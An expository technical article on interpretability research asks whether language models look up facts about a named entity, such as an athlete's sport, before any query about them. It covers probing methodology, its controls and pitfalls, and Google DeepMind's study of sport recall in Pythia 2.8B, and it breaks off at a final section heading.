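# Whether a language model has looked up an entity's attributes before it is asked about them

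## Two accounts of when a model looks up a fact

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a capable model puts most of that probability on "basketball". The prompt does not state this fact, so the model has to retrieve it from its weights, the numbers set by training. The answer alone does not show when the model did so. It may have retrieved Jordan's sport while processing his name, before it had processed any words about sport, or only after "plays the sport of" had made the sport relevant. This timing matters to anyone who wants to find out which facts about a person a model retrieves before it is asked, because in the second case the sport could not be found by examining how the model processes the name.

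### One prompt inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a grid of vectors. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each of the six words in the example is one token. The subject token is the last token of the entity's name, here "Jordan". The final token is "of", from which the model predicts the answer. The query, "plays the sport of", names the relation, which is the kind of fact wanted. The attribute is the value of that relation for Jordan, here "basketball".

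An embedding table supplies a starting vector for each token, and the model passes the six vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the two models that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied, have 48 and 28 layers. Each layer has two parts, and neither overwrites the vector it receives. Both add to it:

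$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, to which attention contributes $a_i^{\ell}$ and the MLP contributes $m_i^{\ell}$. The running sum at one position is the residual stream. For this prompt GPT-2 XL produces 6 × 48 = 288 such states in addition to the embeddings, and the question of when the model retrieves a fact is the question of which state first contains it.

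Attention is the only part that carries information from one position to another. It has several heads. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over positions, takes the weighted average of their states, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result to the position's state. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers often treat the MLP as a memory, in which the first matrix detects a pattern, such as a particular name, and the second outputs the information associated with it.

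After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final token by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J). It then turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that a researcher trains on the model's states. For example, the researcher might take several hundred athletes, collect the model's state at the last token of each name, and train the classifier to output each athlete's sport.

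### What the causal mask guarantees

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Before a head converts its raw scores into weights, the causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. The position of "Jordan" can therefore draw on "Michael" and itself, but not on "plays" or "sport".

At every layer, the state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The embedding at "Jordan" depends on that token alone. If every state after some layer depends only on tokens up to its own position, the same is true after the next layer, because attention mixes only states from the current and earlier positions and the MLP handles one position at a time. After 48 layers, the state at "Jordan" is therefore still a function of two tokens. Leaving aside rounding error, it is the same vector in "Michael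 Jordan plays the sport of", in "Michael Jordan was born in the city of" and in a prompt that stops after "Jordan". If basketball can be read from that state, the model put it there without using the text that asks about sport.

"Unasked" refers to a single run of the model, not to its training. The mask stops the current query from influencing earlier states, but during training, errors at later tokens adjust the weights that produce those states, because later tokens draw on them through attention. A model trained on many sentences that mention an athlete and then their sport can therefore learn to retrieve the sport before any question about it appears.

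The argument also depends on word order. In "The sport played by Michael Jordan is", the word "sport" comes before the name, and the state at "Jordan" may well reflect it. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) faces the same problem in testing whether a model stores a word's last letter with the word or produces it on request. It probes the word's own tokens in a sentence with no question about spelling (*The word "cat" appears in this sentence*). Even there, replacing the opening "The word" with "In the word" raised the probe's accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. This effect is small compared with the signal itself, which was 13 to 51 points above what cruder features of the word could predict, but it limits how precisely one can compare results from different openings.

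### Eager and lazy retrieval

On one account, the model precomputes the attribute. Early and middle layers add information about the entity at the subject token, a process called subject enrichment, so the attribute is readable at "Jordan" before the model has processed any query. On the rival account, called on-demand extraction (informally, lazy retrieval), the model gets the attribute only after the query, at the final token.

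On-demand extraction can mean either of two claims, which are often confused. The strong claim is that the subject token holds only the entity's identity, such as "this is Michael Jordan", and that the attribute first becomes readable after the query. The weak claim is that the attribute is already readable at the subject token, and that after the query the model only selects it and moves it to the final token. Anyone who holds the weak claim accepts precomputation and can dispute only how much work remains for the later layers, particularly the attention heads that extract the attribute.

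Both accounts come from work on where models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, which corrupts the name in a prompt and then restores internal states one at a time to find which ones bring back the right answer. They hypothesised that middle-layer MLPs recall an entity's properties at the subject token and that attention later copies them to the final token. A year later, Geva and colleagues proposed the enrichment and extraction account, in which the model enriches the subject token with many attributes, the relation reaches the final token, and attention there extracts the attribute that fits. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) still start from that sequence.

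*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) makes the contrast precise in a toy setting with $N$ subjects, $R$ relations and one answer for each subject-relation pair. It describes two small transformers that both answer every query correctly.

In one design, the subject's vector consists of $R$ blocks, each holding the answer for one relation, and the MLP uses the query to select which block to pass on. The vector's length and the width of the MLP's hidden layer must both be on the order of $R \log N$. This is the purest form of the weak claim, because the model computes all the answers before the query and only selects one afterwards.

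In the other design, the subject's vector is just long enough to tell the subjects apart, on the order of $\log N$. An MLP stores the answers and matches the exact combination of subject and relation once both are available, so its hidden layer grows with $N \times R$. The strong claim describes this design. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, there are 65,536 combinations to match, whereas the first design's figure, $R \log_2 N$, is only 192. These formulas leave out constant factors, so the numbers show growth and not actual sizes. The total number of parameters is similar in both designs, because the first moves the facts into the table of subject vectors. The two transformers also give identical answers, so nobody could tell them apart by questioning them.

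Real models have many layers, which makes the two accounts somewhat harder to tell apart. As Rohweder and colleagues point out, a lookup in the early and middle layers can fill the subject's state with attributes, and the relation can then select from them. So evidence that MLPs work as lookup tables does not by itself favour on-demand extraction. The lookup can happen before the query only if the table is keyed to the name alone, rather than to the name and the relation together.

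The two claims imply different results for a probe on a bare name. If the strong claim is right, a probe at "Jordan" should do no better at any layer than a guess from the surface form of the name, while a probe at "of" in the full prompt should succeed. If the weak claim is right, the probe at "Jordan" should succeed from some layer onward, even without a query. A probe at the final token cannot distinguish the claims, because it should succeed under both.

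Acharya and colleagues found both patterns in their spelling tasks, across 16 models. A word's last letter was readable at the word itself, with accuracy 31 points above the surface baseline on average. For word length, accuracy at the word's last token was about the same as the baseline, but at the answer position, after the question and three worked examples, it was 38 points above. They do not claim to know the mechanism behind this late signal. Spelling is very different from biography, but the result at least suggests that the answer may vary by attribute. For example, a model could have Jordan's sport available at his name but need the question before it can produce his mother's name.

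### Why "decodable" means linear, and on new entities

We have used "readable" so far without defining it. It can't just mean that some decoder can recover the fact, because any fact the model knows about Jordan is a function of his name, which the model computes from the name and a fixed query. Suppose a researcher uses a complete copy of the model as the decoder, with "plays the sport of" built in. This decoder gets "basketball" from the raw tokens "Michael Jordan", before the first layer has run, and it works equally well for every athlete the model knows, so its success shows only that the name was present.

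Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation keeps all the information in its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this into a proof about sentences, which also applies to names. Write $S$ for the name, $H$ for the state at the subject token, $A$ for the attribute, and $I$ for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The model computes $H$ from $S$, and processing cannot create information, so $I(A;H) \le I(A;S)$. If no two names lead to the same state, one can in principle recover $S$ from $H$, so the two sides are equal. Once attention has brought "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", the state therefore holds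 the same amount of information about the sport before and after the lookup, which changes only the form of that information.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure information with the strongest probe available, and rejected Hewitt and Liang's preference for probes that are poor at memorising. They allowed that one might instead care how easy the information is to extract, but complained that nobody had defined this properly. Ease of extraction is what matters for the timing of a lookup.

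One workable definition is that a model has looked up a fact when a linear probe can decode the fact from the model's state. To decode a sport, for example, the probe computes a score for each possible sport, $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the state, $W$ has one row of weights per sport and $b$ is a constant, and then picks the sport with the highest score. Each relation has its own $W$ and $b$, and the query affects the result only by determining which pair is used. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) describes a closely related property, relational linearity, in which a linear map takes the model's representation of "David Gilmour" alone to its representation of "David Gilmour plays the".

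Restricting the probe to linear maps makes sense because attention heads, MLPs and the unembedding all begin by multiplying the state by a matrix, usually after a rescaling step, so the model's next component can directly read whatever a linear map can. But the restriction also makes a probe's failure weaker evidence than its success. An attribute might be stored at the subject token in a form that takes an MLP to decode, and a linear probe would miss it.

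Linear probes can also succeed by memorising labels. An affine map on vectors with a thousand entries can assign any labels to a thousand entities if their vectors are linearly independent. Hewitt and Liang measured this effect by giving every word a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. On ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that 591 probes with hidden layers fitted their training examples almost perfectly, but 426 of them got fewer than one in ten test items right, even when an item counted as right if the correct answer was anywhere in the probe's top ten.

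The remedy is to test the probe on entities that were not used to fit it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) explains that a probe that has memorised pairs of words and labels falls to chance on new words. The test is especially informative for facts like an athlete's sport, because other athletes' sports are almost no help in predicting Jordan's. If a probe fitted without him still returns "basketball", the fact must have come from the model, which has placed his state on the same side of the boundary as those of other basketball players.

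Both restrictions are needed, because a linear probe can still memorise its training set, and the copy of the model used as a decoder can still answer for held-out athletes from its own stored facts. Even with both restrictions, a probe could use shortcuts that carry over to new names, such as a link between the apparent origin of a surname and a sport. Acharya and colleagues, who also held out words, therefore still measured accuracy against the best prediction from surface features alone.

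If an attribute passes these tests at the subject token, it is available there, which is enough to contradict the strong claim. Testing whether the model goes on to use the attribute requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one method, which removes the directions that the probe relies on and measures how much the model's performance changes.

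## Setting up a test in which the query cannot influence the reading

### The prompt

A prompt about Michael Jordan's sport can take three forms. A bare-name prompt contains only "Michael Jordan". A name-first prompt puts the name before the query, as in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". A query-first prompt puts the query before the name, as in "The sport played by Michael Jordan is".

A researcher can use either the bare-name or the name-first prompt for a reading at the name, because the causal mask makes the state at "Jordan" the same in both. The name-first prompt is convenient because the same run also produces the model's answer, so the researcher can check whether the model knows the fact.

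A query-first prompt cannot by itself separate precomputation from on-demand extraction, since the model may have retrieved the sport at "Jordan" only because the prompt had already asked for it. This limits a good deal of published evidence, because many studies take their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of short factual statements in which this order is common. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) ran 2,000 CounterFact prompts through each of two models, mostly of the form "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the state at the name after a given layer, by copying it into all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the same answer (here, "German"). On average this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The work at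 the name therefore finishes early, but the experiment does not show whether the name's state would have supported "German" if "mother tongue" had not come first. Hochman and colleagues also compared the two orders and found no strong trend, but they warn that this may be because they had few name-first prompts.

Query-first prompts are still useful for comparison with bare names. If the same probe does better on the same athletes when the query comes first, the difference estimates how much information the model adds at the name because of the question.

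Worked examples can also reveal the query before the model reads the entity's name. In a 2023 study of how a model recalls athletes' sports, Google DeepMind's interpretability team opened its main prompts with "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", so it had to repeat the reading on names alone to rule out an effect of that line. Rohweder and colleagues put eight solved examples of a relation before the name when they fit a linear relational embedding (LRE), an affine map from the model's state at the name to its answer.

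Sentence templates need the same check. Ravfogel and colleagues wrote five templates for each relation and used a single one in each probe run. Of their five for a person's century of birth, only "{subj} was born in the {obj}" is safe, because the other four mention centuries or an era before the name. Results from those four show that the attribute is linearly decodable at the name, but it might not be without the hint.

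### An opening token before the name

Prompts that contain only a name, such as "George Brett", are hard to study, as Google DeepMind notes. Models often give the first token of a text an extremely large state vector and treat it unlike any other token, and here the first token is half the prompt. The usual remedy is to put a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker without content, before the name. The athlete study used Pythia 2.8B, whose training texts did not begin with this marker, although the same token separated one document from the next. The team has only anecdotal evidence that the model behaves better with the marker.

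Rohweder and colleagues tested how well scores from their entity lens predicted which relations an LRE could decode. The lens estimates, without reference to any relation, what the state at a name inclines the model to say about the entity. In Qwen3 8B Base, the correlation was only 0.34 when the name opened the prompt. After they noticed very large states at the first position and put a single newline before the name, it rose to 0.66. Without that check, the low figure could have been mistaken for a fact about how Qwen represents entities. Opening with "Entity:" gave 0.73, but unlike a newline, the word also indicates what sort of thing comes next.

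### Which token and which layer

The last token of the name is the natural place to read, because it is the first position where the model has the whole name. At "Michael" alone, the model cannot yet determine which Michael is meant.

This rule can fail for long names. If the first four tokens of a five-token name already identify an athlete, the model may look up the sport at the fourth. Google DeepMind's team suspected this because, for some athletes, the attention head that fetches the sport looked at the second-to-last token of the name. A probe fixed to the last token would then miss some facts that the model had retrieved early. One can instead fit a separate probe at each token of the name, or average the states over all of them. Ravfogel and colleagues got results of similar size using the last token and using the average.

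The best layer also varies by relation. Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers of OLMo-3-7B for each of 28 relations. Layer 17 gave the best LRE for 15 of them, and the best layers for the rest ranged from 5 to 23. Fitting a probe at every layer avoids having to guess the best one, and linear probes take little compute to train.

Taking the best of many probes inflates the score. Suppose a researcher fits probes at 3 tokens and 32 layers, 96 in all, and tests each on 300 athletes. If every probe had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring probe would still score about 57%. Probes at neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the actual inflation would be smaller, but not zero. The researcher can avoid it by choosing the token and layer on one set of entities and reporting accuracy on another. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer for each LRE on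 the same subjects they scored, so they describe their figures as in-sample estimates.

### Which entities to include

A probe cannot find a fact that the model has not learned, so most studies keep only entities for which the model gives the right answer. Google DeepMind's team started with several thousand athletes and kept 1,500 in baseball, basketball and American football.

This filter lets in lucky guesses. In the team's example, the model doesn't know a thousand athletes and guesses one of the three sports at random for each. It will guess correctly for about 333 of them, and those will pass the filter as if the model knew the answers.

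How much the lucky guesses distort the result depends on where the model forms them. Suppose the dataset also contains 1,000 athletes whom the model does know, so the filter keeps 1,333 and a quarter of those are lucky guesses. If the model forms a guess only at the final token, the state at the name contains nothing about it, and the probe gets about a third of the lucky cases right, or 111. Its accuracy is then at most 83% (1,111 of 1,333), even if the model precomputes every sport it knows. If the model instead guesses from the look of the name, the guess may well be readable at the name. The probe then gets nearly all 333 right, and the researcher counts guesses as retrieved facts.

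To reduce the problem, the team required the model to put more than 50% of its probability on the correct sport. This excludes cases where the model splits its probability evenly among three sports, for example, but not cases where it makes a confident guess that is correct.

Confident guesses seem to be common. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which earlier research had treated as known facts. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on heuristics, such as the form of a person's name, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised the fact. In their experiments, exact recall depended on middle-layer MLPs, as previous work had found, whereas guesses and heuristics depended heavily on late MLPs at the final token. A sample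 that mixes recall with guesses and heuristics can therefore make retrieval look later than it is.

Their own filter is much stricter. It requires the answer to be among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the query, and the subject to be popular by Wikipedia page views. It also excludes prompts with any of three surface cues: words shared between subject and answer, a personal name that hints at the answer, or a query that produces the same answer whatever the subject. Only 191 facts passed for GPT-2 XL and 580 for Llama 2 7B. That is enough for tracing individual prompts, but rather few for training probes, because the facts are spread over several relations.

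Another option is to skip the filter and score the probe against the model's own top answer, as Rohweder and colleagues do. The test then shows whether the state at the name already determines what the model will say, and it treats a mistaken belief about Jordan the same as a correct one.

### Two faults in the datasets

Many tests score only the first token of an answer, which Rohweder and colleagues found can make the score almost meaningless. In the standard LRE dataset, which they used, 29 of the 69 different universities begin with "University". The model's own first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that returned "University" for every person would therefore agree with the model 59% of the time, which is also the fitted LRE's score. Parents' names have a similar problem, since many mothers share a first name. Of the distinct mothers in the dataset, 61% share the first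 token of their name with another mother.

OLMo's tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", so the first token of every year was a space. The LREs for presidents' birth years and election years both got perfect scores because each LRE predicted a space, as did the model. When the researchers moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

Scoring the complete answer fixes the problem. Using a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of complete values also fixes it, because "University of Oslo" and "University of Ghana" are separate classes.

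The other fault is that a name may evoke someone or something else. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the entity lens ranked "whistlebl" highest for him. Rohweder and colleagues trace this to Advokatfirmaet Thommessen, a law firm known for its work on digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. The star name "rho01 Cnc" evoked machining, presumably because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control. In each case the end of the name seems to have affected the result more than the beginning.

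A probe for occupation may fail on Rolf Thommessen because the model immediately looked up the wrong Thommessen, rather than because it looks up occupations only after a query. A researcher can catch some of these cases by letting the model continue "Rolf Thommessen is known for" and checking whether it describes the right person. The check has to be repeated for each model, because two models may associate the same name with different entities.

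### What else a successful probe might be reading

Even if the prompt is clean, the entities are well chosen, and a linear probe recovers the sport of athletes outside its training set, there are four possible explanations other than the model having already looked up the sport. Each has its own control.

The name may give the answer away without identifying the person. A model may make Kye Ji-Su a citizen of South Korea, to take an example from Saynova and colleagues, purely because the name looks Korean. Sports are less obvious, but Google DeepMind's team found that even the embedding of the last name token, before any layer has processed it, often carries some hint of the sport. The basic control is therefore to train the same probe on that embedding alone. A tougher version gives the probe the embeddings of the first and last names side by side. A linear probe can then add a hint from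 "Michael" to a hint from "Jordan", but it has no way to express a fact that holds only for the combination, and Jordan's sport is such a fact. (The layer-0 scores that Ravfogel and colleagues report serve much the same purpose.)

Researchers can also test the probe on invented names. Saynova and colleagues used a name generator to create people no model can have memorised anything about. If a probe assigns Sweden to invented people with Swedish-sounding names, it is using the form of the name, and it probably does so for real Swedes as well.

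The probe's accuracy may also reflect an uneven sample. If half of the athletes play baseball, a probe that always answers "baseball" is right 50% of the time. Every accuracy figure should be compared with this majority baseline, and measuring accuracy separately for each sport will show whether the probe has learned anything about the rarer ones.

Correlated attributes are harder to rule out. A probe trained to output a person's native language could do well by reading country of birth, and a probe for a country's capital could do well by reading its largest city. Researchers can check for this by testing on cases where the two attributes differ. For one experiment, Rohweder and colleagues selected 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, including Australia, Brazil and Turkey. A readout that returns Sydney as the capital of Australia has found the largest city instead. They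 also excluded countries such as Ecuador, for which the model gave the same city as both capital and largest city. If there are too few such cases, researchers can measure accuracy within a group that shares the correlated attribute, such as people born in Switzerland, whose native languages vary.

Finally, the probe may succeed because of its own capacity. Hewitt and Liang designed their random-label control tasks for this problem. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. In part-of-speech tagging, shrinking a probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 points to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe at the time, did not reliably increase selectivity.

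Their control needs adapting for entities. A probe can learn a random label only for words in its training data, so if each athlete gets a random sport and the test athletes are all new, the control score will be at chance however much the probe can memorise. A better control gives each surname a random sport, so that every Jordan has the same one, and lets surnames recur between training and test. The score then measures how much a probe can gain by memorising labels for surnames. If it is high, the researcher should split the data so that no surname appears in both sets.

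Selectivity also matters when we compare layers to find where a lookup happens. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes on the first layer of ELMo were 0.6 points more accurate than those on the second, but 5.4 points less selective. This is probably because the first layer makes each word's identity easier to access, which helps a probe to memorise. If we compared layers on accuracy alone, we might place a lookup in an early layer that only makes the entity's name easier to identify.

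Researchers can also build a probe without training it. Google DeepMind's team made one from the model's own weights by multiplying the unembedding rows for the three sports by the matrix that an attention head applies to the state it reads. Such a probe is harder to overfit, and it leaves every athlete available for testing. But some of the risk of overfitting returns if the researcher chooses the head by trying all of them and keeping the best.

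### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher gives a model prompts that contain only a person's name, then fits two linear probes to the model's hidden state at the last token of the name. One probe predicts the person's sport and the other predicts their native language. The researcher tests both on 300 new people, and each probe is right 88% of the time.

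| Attribute (invented data) | Majority baseline | Surname-only probe | Probe on the full state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 50% | 58% | 88% |
| Native language | 70% | 85% | 88% |

For sport, always answering "baseball" is correct for 150 people, the surname-only probe is correct for 174, and the probe on the full state is correct for 264. Surnames therefore help a little, but the surname-only probe still gets 126 people wrong, compared with 36 for the full-state probe. Suppose the full-state probe classifies 100 of those 126 correctly. A probe that had only found a noisy copy of the information in the surname would do badly on these people, so the model must have added something by combining the parts of the name.

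For native language, the same 88% is weak evidence of retrieval. The surname-only probe already gets 255 people right, and the full state adds only 9, a difference that could easily disappear in another sample of 300 people. The model may well have retrieved these people's languages, but this sample is not enough to show it. A better test would use people whose surnames suggest the wrong language, such as English speakers with Italian surnames.

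Even for sport, the probe might be detecting a correlated attribute. If most of the basketball players in the sample were born after 1980 and most of the baseball players before, it might be detecting when an athlete played. A second test on athletes of one generation would settle that.

### When the probe finds nothing

A probe that performs at chance is weak evidence that the attribute is absent, because the probe may be at the wrong layer or the wrong token. On one benchmark, Ravfogel and colleagues found that accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way through the network and dipped slightly at the end. A plausible reason is that the last layers at "Jordan" prepare a prediction of the next word, which is rarely "basketball". The token may be wrong if the model identified the entity before the name was complete. Running probes across layers and name tokens addresses both problems.

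The encoding may also be nonlinear. In that case, a probe with a small hidden layer should succeed on new entities where a linear probe fails, and its success would be evidence of an early lookup. The surname and random-label controls would matter even more for this probe, because it is better at using any hints in the names.

Sometimes a probe fails because of how it was fitted. Evan Hernandez and colleagues had estimated linear maps from a handful of examples and found none from a subject's state to the answer token's output vector, which is its row in the unembedding matrix. Ravfogel and colleagues later found such a map after making two changes. They used far more people, companies and films per relation, and they trained the probe to match the output vector's direction rather than its length, because probes trained on squared error had shrunk their outputs towards zero.

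A negative result needs a positive control. The researcher can apply the same probing method to the same athletes at the final token of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the model is about to produce the answer. If the probe fails there too, the method is at fault. If it succeeds there but fails at every layer and every token of the name, on-demand extraction becomes the better explanation.

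## Reading an athlete's sport from the name alone

Several of the examples above come from *Fact Finding*, a study of athletes that Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published as a series of five posts in December 2023. They wanted to reverse-engineer the neurons that store facts, and by their own account they mostly failed. But they first had to find where the model retrieves an athlete's sport, and they succeeded at that.

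They used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model they found that could name the sports of a large number of athletes. It has 32 layers, numbered from 0, and each state is a vector of 2,560 numbers. For each of the 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players, the prompt began with the line about Tiger Woods and golf, followed by a line in the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Without the opening line, Pythia put a lot of probability on "his" or "her" as the next word. They chose golf because it would not bias the model towards any of the three sports.

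Sport suited their purpose because hundreds of athletes share each value, and because one part of a name is rarely enough to determine it.

### Tracing the answer back to the name

The team worked backwards from the output. Take a prompt about Tim Duncan, who played basketball, and another about George Brett, who played baseball. The researchers recorded what one attention head added at the final token in Brett's run and inserted it into Duncan's run. They inserted it only on the direct path from that head to the unembedding, so no later layer could react to the change. They then measured how much the gap between the scores for "basketball" and "baseball" changed. They repeated this for every head and every MLP and found that only a few components had much direct effect.

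The six most important heads mostly attended from the final token to the last token of the athlete's name. Otherwise, they usually attended to a newline or the start-of-text marker, as heads often do when there is no relevant information to move. A head only averages states and multiplies the result by a matrix, so it cannot work out a sport from a name by itself. If its output directly favours "baseball", the state it read must already contain the sport in linear form. Google DeepMind's team calls this picture approximate because some of the heads also gave noticeable weight to "plays", "sport" and sometimes "golf".

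Head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20) mattered most. At the final token, it copies the sport from the name into the model's prediction. It also attends to its own position at the name and writes a second copy of the sport there. The next five heads get much of their effect by reading this second copy.

### A probe made from the model's own weights

When L16H20 attends entirely to the name, it adds $W_O W_V h$ at the final token, where $h$ is the rescaled state at the name and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. The unembedding then scores each word by taking the dot product of its own row with that vector. Multiplying these steps together gives a probe for the sport:

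$$\text{score}_s(h) = u_s^{\top} W_O W_V (h - \bar{h})$$

Here $u_s$ is the unembedding row for "baseball", "basketball" or "football", and $\bar{h}$ is the average state over the athletes. The probe predicts the sport with the highest score. It has 2,560 weights for each sport, and all 7,680 come from Pythia's original training.

The weights-derived probe is not fitted to labels, so it cannot memorise them, and the team could test it on the whole sample. A trained linear probe with the same number of weights could memorise the athletes' labels, because there are fewer athletes (1,500) than dimensions (2,560). The athletes did influence the choice of head, but the team chose L16H20 for its effect on the model's output, not for the accuracy of the resulting probe.

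The researchers then replaced everything the model does from layer 16 onward with this probe. The model's original accuracy was 100% because they had kept only athletes whose sport it got right. With the probe, accuracy fell to 98%. They attribute at least part of the loss to athletes whose sport L16H20 reads from an earlier token of the name.

They measured accuracy rather than the model's confidence because they expected the later heads mostly to amplify a sport that L16H20 had already identified. Amplification raises the model's confidence in its top answer without changing which answer that is.

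### The layer at which the sport appears

A reading just before layer 16 doesn't show where in the first half of the network the lookup happened, so the team applied the same probe to earlier states at the name, subtracting each layer's own average. Accuracy was already about 90% by layer 6 and had largely levelled off by around layer 8. These figures may well be underestimates, because the probe's weights come from a head that reads the state at layer 16, and a probe fitted to an earlier layer could use the directions that best suit that layer.

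Part of that 90% accuracy comes from guessing based on the surname, whose embedding already carries some information about the sport. The team therefore claims only that most of the accuracy beyond what the last token alone provides appears after the model has assembled the whole name.

One result seemed to conflict with such an early lookup. When the researchers traced what L16H20 reads at the name, the MLPs in layers 8, 11 and 13 had especially large effects. They hypothesize that these layers strengthen the representation of a sport that earlier layers have already retrieved. This would explain why the later MLPs matter so much to the output even though the probe's accuracy hardly improves after layer 8.

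To check that the model uses the information the probe reads, the team intervened on it. For much of the project they had worked with an ordinary trained probe, a logistic regression on the state at the name, which also reached good accuracy on held-out athletes by layer 6. The rows of such a probe span a subspace of at most three dimensions. If $P$ is the projection onto that subspace, one can give Duncan the sport-related part of Brett's state and leave the rest alone:

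$$h' = h_{\text{Duncan}} - P\,h_{\text{Duncan}} + P\,h_{\text{Brett}}$$

Patching the subspace changed the model's output, which suggests that later layers use this part of the state. Makelov and colleagues had recently shown that such patches can mislead by activating a normally inactive pathway. The team replied that this is mainly a risk when researchers find a subspace by optimising its effect on the output, whereas they had fitted theirs only to predict the sport. That reduces the risk but does not entirely remove it. The tracing of the attention heads, which did not depend on the trained probe, also indicates that the model reads the sport from the name.

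### Removing the prompt

All the readings so far came from prompts that had already mentioned golf, so Pythia might have retrieved Brett's sport only because of that hint.

To test this, the researchers gave the model only the beginning-of-sequence marker and a name, such as "George Brett", and applied the weights-derived probe to the state at the last token. The probe was slightly less accurate, but it could still identify the sport fairly accurately from early layers. So Pythia retrieves these athletes' sports when it processes their names, even if nothing before the name suggests that sport is relevant. This contradicts the strong claim of on-demand extraction for this attribute in this model.

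The small drop may mean that the golf line helps slightly, but it might also occur because models behave oddly on very short texts. The test does not separate the two explanations.

The same Google DeepMind team observed that putting "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" made little difference to the state at "Jordan", and wondered whether earlier context generally has little effect on early layers. In the last post of the series, they took passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and kept only the last few tokens of each. They compared the state at the final token with its state in the full passage, using cosine similarity after subtracting the average state. A value of 1 would mean that the two states point in the same direction.

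Similarity was high in the earliest layers and fell gradually until about layer 10. But even after layer 0 it was often below 0.95, and it stayed below 1 when the researchers kept ten tokens, so early layers use some distant context. Punctuation and common words such as "and" depended more on distant text, while word fragments and less common words depended on it very little. Names resemble the second group, which fits the finding that an athlete's sport hardly depends on the prompt.

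### Assembling the name and looking it up

Before the MLPs can look up Michael Jordan's sport, attention has to bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Google DeepMind's team found that attention in the first two layers, layers 0 and 1, does nearly all of this. Replacing the output of every attention head from layer 2 onward with its average reduced accuracy only slightly, but removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 drastically reduced recall.

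They concluded that the process has two stages. In the first, which they call token concatenation, layers 0 and 1 combine the name's tokens at its last position. In the second, the lookup, the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn this combined name into a state from which a linear map can read the sport. With attention removed from the second stage, the lookup consists of five MLPs applied one after another at a single token.

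Each simplification costs some accuracy, so the team also measured them in combination:

| What the probe reads | After layer 6 | Just before layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| State at the name in the full prompt | about 90% | 98% |
| Bare name, with attention averaged out from layer 2 onward | 85% | 94% |
| The same, with the MLP in layer 1 also averaged out | 81% | 90% |

The team chose layer 6 as the end of the lookup partly for convenience. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly as they included more layers, with diminishing returns after about layer 5, and they say that nearly any endpoint from layer 4 to layer 15 would have been defensible.

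For names of exactly two tokens, they simplified the first stage further. In Pythia, the attention and the MLP of a layer both receive the same input, so the MLP in layer 0 sees a single token's embedding and acts as a second embedding table. The researchers also fixed the attention weights at their average values. The input to the lookup is then a plain sum:

$$x = (e_J + m_J) + \big(A_0 e_M + A_1(e_M + m_M)\big) + c$$

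The subscripts $J$ and $M$ stand for "Jordan" and "Michael". For each token, $e$ is its embedding and $m$ is the output of the layer-0 MLP. The matrices $A_0$ and $A_1$ collect what the heads in layers 0 and 1 do to the first name, and $c$ is a constant from the marker at the start. Because the first name passes through these matrices and the surname does not, the model can distinguish the first name "Duncan" from the surname "Duncan".

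This stripped-down model classified 86% of the two-token athletes correctly. The sample differs from the one in the table, so the figures are not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's team also noticed that the layer-1 MLP, which they had removed, seemed to help later heads detect whether a name belonged to an athlete, though it mattered little for identifying the athlete's sport.

### Why the lookup needs both tokens at once

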